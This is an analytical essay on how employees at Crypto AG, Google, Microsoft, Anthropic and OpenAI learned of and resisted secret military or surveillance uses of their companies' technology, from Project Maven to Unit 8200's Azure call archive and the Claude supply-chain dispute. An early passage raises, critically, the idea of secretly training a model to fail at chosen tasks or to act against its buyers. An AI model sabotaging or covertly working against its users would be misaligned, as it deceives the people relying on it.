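At Crypto AG and at today's AI developers, most employees build a commercial product in good faith while a few people know about its secret use. But Crypto AG hid that the secret use existed, and its engineers believed they were making secure machines. AI developers have announced their classified contracts, so their employees know that a secret use exists but not what it involves. Hundreds of Google employees could therefore sign a letter against classified work in 2026, while Caflisch and Spörndli first had to work out whether their suspicions were true.

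Employees of AI companies are worse off in another respect. Crypto AG's deception was inside the product, so a good engineer with a machine and some sample text could find it, much as Mark Klein inferred surveillance from AT&T's equipment. A language model on a classified network may be the same model that its developers test every day. They could examine it for years without learning whom an agency investigates or targets with it, because that information is in the agency's prompts and decisions.

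Quiet repair is also harder to justify in AI work. When Frutiger fixed Syria's encryptor, he gave the customer what it thought it had bought. An AI engineer who secretly trained a military model to fail at certain tasks would be deceiving the customer without knowing which tasks were harmful. A closer parallel to Crypto AG would be a developer that secretly built a model to act against its buyers. Employees who trained or tested that model would have some chance of detecting the deception, as Spörndli and Caflisch did.

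Employees who are told that a classified use exists may still not know what kind of use it is. Wagner calmed his engineers with a true but incomplete statement about government limits. An AI company could similarly describe a contract as logistics or translation when it also covers something more troubling, and its managers might not know that the description was incomplete.

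## Google in 2018: drone footage, a refused security feature and a secret search engine

In 2018 Google employees objected to three of the company's projects, and each time management made at least some concessions. As far as the public record shows, Google's part in these projects involved no classified information. Managers hid two of the projects by choice, so employees who found out about them risked their jobs, but not prison, if they discussed or leaked them.

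### How staff learned about Project Maven

The Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. According to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the department wanted software that would detect vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories and track people as they came and went. Google won part of the work that September.

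Google worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, telling colleagues that the company would receive $15 million over 18 months. Google expected this to grow to $250 million a year. Black wrote that the Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless", and that Maven was "directly related" to a much bigger cloud contract. She warned that the news would get out eventually and suggested that Google announce it on its own terms, but Google made no announcement. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's head scientist, worried that journalists would accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons.

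Most staff outside the cloud division did not know about the contract until February 2018, five months after Google signed it, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Employees then shared information about it on an internal mailing list, and Gizmodo published the story about a week later. Google replied that the software it was supplying was open source, used unclassified data and flagged images for human review "for non-offensive uses only".

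Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. After journalists reported the larger figures, she wrote to employees that she had not always had accurate information. She had put off correcting the number because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle". Even at a company known for its openness, employees got more accurate information about the contract from leaked emails than from the executive in charge of it.

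### The petition and the decision not to renew

The petition's signers asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel Maven and adopt a policy against building warfare technology (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). By May nearly 4,000 people had signed, roughly 5% of full-time staff. They wrote that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). This anticipated the defense that Google only supplied a tool.

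About a dozen employees resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who left in April, complained that management had not explained clearly how the military was using Google's software. He objected partly to the project and partly to being unable to judge it.

On June 1 Greene told the cloud staff that Google would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that the work would continue until the contract expired in March 2019, and that Google did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts. Google declined to comment publicly on the decision. Greene told the meeting that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash*, which relays Gizmodo's account.

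Staff pressure best explains the decision. Google was giving up a contract it expected to grow more than tenfold, and there is no sign that the Pentagon wanted to end it. But much of the pressure came through the press. Li had feared bad publicity before any protest began, and the employees produced a lot of it. More than 700 academics also wrote to the company.

According to Fortune (2021), Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, later said that Google's managers had been "caught flat-footed" by protesters who were outnumbered by the company's military veterans and their families. That comparison is weak evidence of support for Maven, because nobody had asked the veterans what they thought of it. Brown also doubted that management fully supported the protesters' agenda. If he was right, Google's managers gave way to an organized 5% because they were unprepared rather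 than persuaded.

### The AI principles

Pichai published a set of AI principles on June 7, promising that they were "not theoretical concepts" but "concrete standards". Google listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, though it would go ahead where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
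- surveillance tools that break "internationally accepted norms"
- anything meant for a purpose that conflicts with international law or human rights, as most countries understand them

It would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

Employees now had a written standard they could quote to a manager, but its wording was open to interpretation. A manager could have argued that Maven's principal purpose was to label objects in video, and Google had already called the project non-offensive. Management also controlled the body that applied the principles. In March 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that an unnamed company taking over Google's part of Maven would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved this, according to The Intercept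 (2019).

### Who took over Maven

Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another firm then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that firm and stopped the work. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) takes these details from a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. Microsoft started $30 million of related work in 2019 and Amazon $20 million in 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the leading supplier and won a deal worth up to $229 million in 2022 (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). In the first half of 2026, American forces reportedly used Maven's software in the war against Iran and in capturing the president of Venezuela.

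Kraus calls Google's departure a major setback for Maven, though the project was already running at more than 60 sites in 2018. The protest changed who did the work and may have slowed it, but it did not stop the use the signers objected to.

Some people on the project thought that even a delay did harm. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not held back AI analysis of drone video. Nobody can test this claim, and Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, so it is far from obvious that better-funded software would have recognized the mistake. Still, employees who refuse such work should accept that refusing can also lead to deaths, particularly when they cannot see how the military uses the system.

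The controversy may also have made Maven harder to scrutinize. Not long after the protests, the project became exempt from journalists' requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and its budget is classified. Kraus does not say that the protests caused the exemption. Either way, employees of the companies that replaced Google had less public information about Maven.

### The engineers who refused to build an air gap

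Earlier in 2018, a group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. Colleagues called them the "Group of Nine". The feature was an air gap, which Bloomberg described as putting one customer's data and computing on hardware physically separate from other customers' machines. Security experts disagreed about how much protection this added, but intelligence and defense agencies wanted it.

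Google had just received a "Moderate" federal security rating, enough for almost 80% of government cloud contracts. Amazon and Microsoft had "High" ratings and had built separate clouds for government customers. Google had no such cloud, so its government business depended on the engineers who built its ordinary one. Those engineers had no security clearances and had not chosen careers in defense. They could tell what the security feature was for from the customers who wanted it, without knowing about any secret operation.

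Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers out and said the company would postpone the feature, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Another said the group had managed to reduce the feature's scope. Hölzle had faced a similar protest in 2013, when several engineers threatened to resign over allegations that Google had helped with the surveillance Edward Snowden revealed. A former executive who attended the 2013 meeting said Hölzle had supported those engineers.

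The nine engineers' skills gave them little leverage, because the feature was not technically difficult and Google could easily have assigned others to it. But a manager looking for replacements would have had to ask people who had heard about the refusal, and many of them admired it. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the boycott was a catalyst for the larger protests against Maven. If they were right, the engineers' influence over their colleagues mattered more than their skill.

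The timing also helped. The nine refused to build something that did not yet exist, whereas the Chicago scientists petitioned President Truman when the atomic bomb was nearly ready. Google has since built a fully air-gapped product, so the nine delayed the technology at most. Later employees have much less chance of learning what customers do with that product.

### Google leaves the Pentagon cloud competition

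The bigger contract Black had in mind was apparently the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a plan to move much of the Pentagon's computing to one company's cloud. It was worth up to $10 billion over ten years and included classified data. On October 8, 2018, four days before bids were due, Google said it would not compete.

The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race* quotes Google's two reasons for not bidding on the JEDI contract. Google "couldn't be assured" that the contract would align with its AI principles, and parts of the work were beyond the government certifications it held at the time. Google also said it would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers.

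AI Business (2018) reported that the Tech Workers Coalition, an advocacy group, credited sustained pressure from workers. Staff pressure probably contributed, since Google cited the principles that had come out of the Maven protest. The air-gap refusal may have contributed too, because Google lacked certifications that the feature would have helped it obtain. But Google needed more than an air gap to catch up with its rivals, and nobody has shown that it would have qualified by October if the nine had agreed to build one.

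Google also had a commercial reason to withdraw. Competitors widely expected Amazon to win, and a company that expects to lose can improve its reputation by leaving on principle. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, notes it was unclear why Google decided only four days before the deadline. In 2021 Google sought a share of the successor contract, which the Pentagon opened to several companies. The single-supplier rule and the missing certifications seem to have mattered at least as much as the principles.

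### Dragonfly and its privacy reviewers

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, then withdrew, citing censorship and the hacking of activists' email accounts. In 2016 Pichai and a few other executives began planning a return under the codename Dragonfly. The new search app would have blocked thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "student protest", and linked people's searches to their phone numbers.

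Google told only a few hundred of its 88,000 workers about Dragonfly. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) draws on accounts from four people who worked on the project. Managers threatened to fire some staff if they discussed Dragonfly with colleagues outside it. Executives often avoided written notes, and teams within the project had to communicate through the office of Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China. One employee said the leaders' biggest fear was that "internal opposition would slow our operations". If so, they compartmentalized the project specifically to prevent dissent.

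Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at Google, was responsible for producing Dragonfly's privacy review. Google required one before every launch, so he had access to the project and an official channel for raising concerns. He warned executives that Chinese users could face interrogation or detention for what they searched. When Beaumont heard what the reviewers planned to check, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions," according to Zunger.

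The six to eight privacy and security reviewers went ahead and wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that Google would be expected to operate as part of the Chinese state's system of policing and surveillance, with little or no legal way to resist its requests. Zunger planned to present this to Pichai and other leaders, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed. It took place in late June 2017 without the reviewers, because nobody had told them about it. Zunger had already accepted another job, and said he would probably have resigned in protest otherwise.

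Caesar Sengupta, an executive with a leading role in Dragonfly, denied that the privacy and security teams had been sidelined (Gallagher, 2018, *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*). Zunger's account is more convincing because he gave it under his own name and three other people independently confirmed it.

### Why Dragonfly stopped

In June 2018, Google promised not to build technology whose purpose contravened human rights. Most employees could not hold it to that promise over Dragonfly until *The Intercept* revealed the project that August. Employees then protested, and 14 human rights groups, several senators and Vice President Mike Pence criticized the plan.

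Google's privacy staff also learned from the press that Dragonfly's engineers had been collecting searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory Google owned. The site passed its visitors' searches on to Baidu, China's leading search engine. The engineers used the searches to check which websites in Google's results the Chinese censors would block, and compiled a blacklist of thousands. Under company rules, the privacy staff should have reviewed this use of people's searches. They confronted the executives in charge, who then barred the engineers from using the data. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reported these events.

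The engineers had to switch to Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were a poor guide to what people in China looked for. Google moved several groups of engineers to other work. One source said that losing the data had "stopped progress".

In 2017 the reviewers had warned about what the Chinese government might do with a future product, and Beaumont could treat this as interference in his decisions. A year later they could point to a rule that the project had already broken. This narrower charge was easier to uphold, as with William Binney's complaint about the NSA. But the reviewers could use the rule only because of a leak.

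Google played the project down in public. Pichai called it an "experiment", although in July 2018 the company's search chief had told engineers to have it ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed". In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told a Senate hearing that "we have terminated that", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). He gave no reason in that exchange. Insiders had reported that Dragonfly's code was changed about 900 times between December and February, when work had supposedly stopped. Google called this "wholly inaccurate speculation", according to TechSpot (2019).

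Dragonfly might have failed even if no employee had objected. Google needed Beijing's approval, and managers had told staff that the main obstacle was the trade war between the United States and China, which had slowed the negotiations. The reviewers' objection best explains why development stalled in late 2018, but Washington's hostility and the trade dispute probably did more to stop Google from restarting it.

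### What Google changed afterwards

In Google's annual staff survey for 2018, 74% said they had confidence in Pichai and his team, down 18 points from the year before, according to Fortune. Employees had also staged a mass walkout that year over the company's handling of sexual harassment, so the three disputes do not account for the whole fall. Google maintained that the activists were a small, vocal group who did not represent the rest of the staff.

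In August 2019 Google issued guidelines discouraging political arguments at work. That November it dismissed four employees who had been active in protests. Google said they had broken its data-security rules by searching for and sharing material outside their jobs, while the employees said it was punishing them for organizing. In December 2020 federal labor officials filed a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully dismissing some of its activists. Many employees had learned about Maven by looking into projects that were not their own, and the dismissals, justified or not, gave other employees a reason not to do the same.

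Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven. "It is harder to organize internally now," she says in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, a *Fortune* article by Beatrice Nolan (2026). Laura Nolan was not at Google for most of this period, and a company can have ordinary reasons to retire old software. But the effect she describes is plausible, because employees had learned about Maven and found others who objected through a mailing list.

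On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) found in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the list was still online on January 30. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained in the company's *Responsible AI* that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in a global competition over it. They wanted companies and governments to work together on AI that "supports national security".

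Google kept a commitment to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it replaced the specific prohibitions with a statement that it would assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Previously, an employee could argue that a project was a weapon and that Google had promised not to build weapons. Under the new policy, the employee has to show that management weighed the benefits and risks wrongly, which is very hard without knowing how the customer uses the product. The following year, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

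## Microsoft and Google cloud services for the Israeli military

Google employees could object to Project Maven in 2018 because they found out what the software was for. Employees can learn much less from a cloud contract, because the customer rents storage, computing power and AI tools and decides how to use them. Staff at Microsoft and Google had this difficulty when they protested sales to the Israeli military. Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 and kept its contract, while Microsoft cut off some services to the military in September 2025.

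### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

Unit 8200 is Israel's military surveillance agency, roughly equivalent to the NSA. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to discuss moving secret intelligence into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, published on August 6, 2025, reported that from 2022 the unit used Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls a day made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, typically for about a month. Officers previously had to select a target before they could record that person's calls. The stored recordings let them go back and listen to the conversations of someone who had only just attracted their interest.

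Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to identify bombing targets in Gaza. One said that when the unit lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone in the West Bank, it looked for an excuse in the recordings. Several also said the system had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis.

The Guardian and its two partner publications based their reporting on leaked Microsoft files and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. The files suggest Microsoft engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio. The engineers worked with Unit 8200 daily on security, under instructions not to mention it by name. Some Microsoft staff in Israel, including former members of the unit, appear to have known what it hoped to achieve. There is no public sign that any of them objected inside the company.

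Microsoft replied that it had not been aware of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. It said Nadella had joined the meeting for only ten minutes and nobody had discussed the content of the data. According to Microsoft's own record of the meeting, Nadella suggested starting with certain workloads and moving gradually towards 70% of the unit's data. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, but this denial became hard to believe after Microsoft checked its records.

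### The review that found no evidence

Microsoft had already investigated its Israeli business once, after employees complained and press reports in early 2025 described the military's use of Azure. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of staff and examined documents. In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

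The statement also said that Microsoft could not see software that customers ran on their own machines, or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. The archive of calls was on Microsoft's own servers in Europe, so neither gap explains how the reviewers missed it. The obstacle there was Microsoft's privacy commitment not to open customers' content in this kind of investigation, so the reviewers depended on documents and on what employees told them.

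After the August article, senior people at Microsoft suspected that some workers in Israel had concealed what they knew when the first reviewers questioned them, according to Globes' *Microsoft president*. The suspicion is unproven, but the first review's finding of "no evidence" was still weak because the reviewers could not examine the data and relied partly on people who had reasons to keep quiet.

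### What changed Microsoft's mind

Nine days after the article appeared, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the allegations were "additional and precise". On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry.

Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* lists the company's evidence as its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records showed that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the newspaper's account, but they could not show whose calls the unit had stored. Microsoft never listened to the recordings, and The Decoder criticized it for this when the inquiry closed. According to Microsoft's *Summary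 of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company instead gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. A supplier can therefore act on strong suspicion without reading a customer's data, provided that its contract lets it suspend the service.

Many of those records must have existed in May, but the reviewers had no reason to look for a particular customer storing a particular kind of data in a particular country until the article gave them one. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access.

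Staff pressure had a smaller and less certain effect. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that an employee interrupted Nadella's conference speech in May 2025, and that workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters that August. Protesters later occupied Smith's office. A photo caption in The New Arab says that Microsoft fired or police arrested a dozen employees over the protests. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid pointed out that Microsoft had acted less than a month after the office sit-in, The Verge reported. But Microsoft had announced the second review before the encampment and the sit-in, so neither can have caused it. They may have made it harder for Microsoft to end the review without acting. Earlier protests had helped bring about the first review, but that review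 led to no changes.

Employees still played a significant part. The newspaper had internal Microsoft files because somebody with access to them had passed them on. The public does not know who did this or why, and some of the intelligence sources defended the system. If even one source acted out of conscience, it had an effect through an unauthorized disclosure and through journalists who combined what people in two organizations knew.

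The effect on the surveillance itself was modest. Unit 8200 moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the article, before Microsoft had disabled anything, and reportedly planned to move it to Amazon's (Davies and Abraham, 2025, in *Israel/OPT*). The campaigners also complained that the decision covered only one unit and left most of the military's contract intact.

### Cleared staff and the new reporting route

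Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 and said that its factual findings had not changed. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that investigators had examined conflicting loyalties among staff in Tel Aviv, who had obligations to Microsoft but also supported the Israeli military after Hamas's October 7, 2023 attack on Israel. Several employees managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists.

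These employees could see far more than their colleagues in the United States, but many may have thought that helping the unit was right. An employee's conscience can check a use only if the employee thinks the use is wrong, and people with a personal connection to the customer are less likely to think so.

The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left in the spring of 2026, and local media linked the departure to breaches of the company's ethics code. The digital rights group EFF cited reports that Microsoft had fired the manager. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* says that headquarters had a lasting distrust of the local leadership, and that executives there apparently feared other Israeli bodies were secretly breaking the terms of use. Microsoft's published summary does not mention the departures.

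In November 2025, Microsoft added a category called "Trusted Technology Review" to the internal website where staff already reported legal and ethical problems. More than 200,000 workers can use it, according to Newsio's *Microsoft letting employees raise concerns about products after Middle East controversy* (2025). In a memo that GeekWire published in full, Smith invited employees to report practices that may violate the company's policies on developing and deploying its technology. Employees can report anonymously, and the company's rule against retaliation applies.

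An engineer who learned that a customer was storing intercepted calls would now have an obvious place to report it. But most employees will never learn of such a thing, and those who do may hold a foreign government's security clearance that forbids them to tell headquarters. Microsoft seems to have recognized this problem. In its summary, the company promises to review how it manages clearances in certain countries and to give clearer guidance to the staff who hold them. It also promises to obey each country's clearance laws, so it cannot simply order these employees to report what they see. Microsoft gives no figures for how many people have used the new reporting route or for the outcomes of their reports.

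The Israeli news site ynet reported in July 2026 that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power. In December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft for hosting an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. The groups cited internal records from a Microsoft whistleblower, which Amnesty International's technical laboratory had reviewed, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. It is unclear whether the whistleblower had first tried to raise concerns internally.

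### What Google accepted in Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. A few months earlier, Google's lawyers, policy staff and consultants had warned executives that Israel could use Google's services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank, The New York Times later reported.

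The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a confidential assessment in which staff also warned that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software. Google could not restrict which information or services the defense ministry and the Israel Security Agency moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for anything legal under the laws that applied to them, much like the "any lawful use" terms in American contracts. Israel could extend the agreement for up to 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away". A human rights consultancy that Google had hired recommended withholding AI and machine learning from the Israeli military, but the contract seems to have left Google no way to do this.

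Google estimated that a data center built for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 from government and private customers. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes a December 2020 email in which a company lawyer told executives that Google would have to accept a "non negotiable contract", which the government could change on its own. A lawyer at Israel's finance ministry later told reporters that, under the tender requirements, Google could not cut off the government's service.

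Google's reply has barely changed since. It says that Nimbus is for ordinary government work on its commercial cloud, that the ministries have agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the contract is "not directed at" secret or especially sensitive work, or at military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. Kent Walker, by then Google's president of global affairs, gave employees a similar assurance in October 2024. But a contract that is not "directed at" military work can still permit it, and according to the Israeli government's overview of the contract, only "adjusted" terms apply and the government may use any service in the catalog. The adjusted terms might still contain some of Google's usual prohibitions, but they are confidential, so employees had to take Walker's word for how much protection they gave.

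### The team that Google could not question

Google's internal reports also describe a Classified Team of Israeli employees with security clearances. The team would receive information from the Israeli government that it could not share with Google, and would train and hold joint drills with Israeli security agencies. The Intercept reports that Google offered no other country this arrangement at the time. A separate contract, code-named Natrolite, was to cover classified workloads, and Google did not answer questions about its role in that work.

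The employees on this team were therefore the most likely to learn of a harmful use and the least able to report it to their employer. Google's managers could not have checked what the team knew. The documents do not show that any member learned of an abuse, and much of what the government shared may have concerned threats to the data centers. The arrangement still shows that a supplier's employees can know a secret without the company learning it.

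### The sit-ins of April 2024

Google staff had been protesting against Nimbus since 2021, and some resigned. *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* reports that the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid was protesting against the contract's undisclosed details as much as its publicly known ones.

On April 16, 2024, employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the cloud division head's office, and demanded that the company drop the contract. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week. It said all of them had taken part in disruptive activity inside its buildings, while the organizers said some had been bystanders. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. Google had yielded to employee protests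 over Maven in 2018, but this time it dismissed dozens of employees rather than negotiate.

In 2021, Google's own advisers gave warnings about the contract that matched much of what the protesters later said. Google's decision to discipline employees for occupying an office does not in itself show that it was wrong about the contract. The protesters could not quote the warnings because newspapers did not report them until months after the dismissals. Google made no publicly visible changes after those reports. In 2025, the board of its parent company, Alphabet, opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent review of whether customers' military and surveillance uses contributed to human rights harms.

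Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that Nimbus was still in force in October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer, named it among her reasons for resigning. Earlier that year, students walked out of a speech by Pichai over Google's work with Israel, according to Israelnetz's *Google und Israel* (2026).

### Did outside evidence make the difference?

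Microsoft's two reviews best support the idea that outside evidence mattered more than conscience alone. Employees objected before both, but only the second, which followed a detailed disclosure, led the company to act. The comparison is imperfect because investors were also pressing Microsoft and the war's death toll was still rising. But the speed of the company's response and Smith's explanation both suggest that the article prompted it to act.

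Google's case complicates this explanation, because journalists obtained leaked documents about Nimbus too. Those documents showed that Google had accepted a risk it could not monitor, but not that a particular unit was using a particular service in a way Google prohibited. Microsoft had to answer an allegation it could check against its bills and emails, whereas Google could keep repeating a general statement about its terms.

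The contracts also differed. Microsoft's standard terms banned mass surveillance, and it could disable individual services while keeping most of the business. Google would probably have had to break its contract to do the same. Microsoft might have been in that position too if it had won its own bid for Nimbus. Its bid reportedly failed because it would not accept all of Israel's demands, according to GeekWire. Google and Amazon reportedly accepted a demand to send coded payments warning Israel whenever they gave its data to foreign courts or investigators, according to a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon denied having any process for getting around its confidentiality obligations on binding legal orders.

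A comparison of only two companies cannot separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the contract. Amazon offers a rough test, because it shared the Nimbus contract with Google and could read the same article as Microsoft. Unit 8200 reportedly still planned to move the recordings to Amazon, so it evidently did not expect the article alone to make Amazon refuse them.

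## Anthropic and OpenAI on classified Pentagon networks

Microsoft could look for signs of Unit 8200's archive in its own billing records and emails. Anthropic had much less information about how the Pentagon used Claude, because the department accessed the model through partner companies and Anthropic could not view the prompts. This limited what its employees could learn from the company. To address this problem, OpenAI promised that some of its own staff would work alongside the military.

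The Pentagon could also choose to brief its suppliers. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the publication sued to obtain. Under the agreements, the companies could receive "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". But the department decided what went into a briefing, so a company could not rely on briefings to learn of a use that the department preferred not to disclose.

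### Anthropic's two limits

By January 2026, Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

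Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with labeling its maker a risk.

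Amodei replied on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been exchanging draft terms with Amodei, wrote to him in an email, "I think we are very close here".

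### The lawsuits and the replacements

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month. On August 27 she struck down one of the two designations, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The second designation was still in force, and the following week Michael announced that the company was still a designated risk, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

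The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided whether to hear the case by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would. Morse based this on three earlier cases in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

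Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to DW. Michael told CNBC that relying on one company would have been irresponsible, The Commercial Dispatch reported. Anthropic had far more leverage than a group of its employees would have had, but its refusal mainly changed who supplied the models.

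The dispute may have helped later suppliers get better wording. A person familiar with one company's agreement said it called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously, and for respect for constitutional rights. Google's terms were looser, and its staff objected to them separately.

### A question about the Venezuela raid

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court, the company had raised concerns with the military contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the raid. Michael used the episode to justify the supply chain label, writing that it raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Bot Mutiny quotes this passage from the court's opinion.

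Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin found nothing in the government's file showing whether the Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's reliability, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use, and before the department imposed the label, Amodei had assured it that Anthropic had no objection.

A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its product has to ask someone who can. Michael's memo presents such a question from Anthropic as the final sign of the company's "hostile posture". Managers at other suppliers now have a reason not to ask, and an employee who wants an answer needs a manager to take the risk of asking.

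The Pentagon's worry had some basis, since an officer who hears that a supplier is asking about a mission may wonder whether its support will continue. But Anthropic could not switch Claude off, and Amodei had already addressed the concern. It is also unclear how much the question mattered, because the appeals court held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

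In his February statement, Amodei said Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". The company restricted two categories of use and left decisions about individual operations to the government. An employee who thought a raid was wrong could therefore have cited a company rule only if the raid involved one of the two prohibited uses.

### The strike on a school in Iran

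The military reportedly kept using Claude in the war against Iran after Trump's order. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which came out of the project Google left in 2019. On the first day of the war, an American airstrike on a girls' school killed 120 children. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, and he said he did not know.

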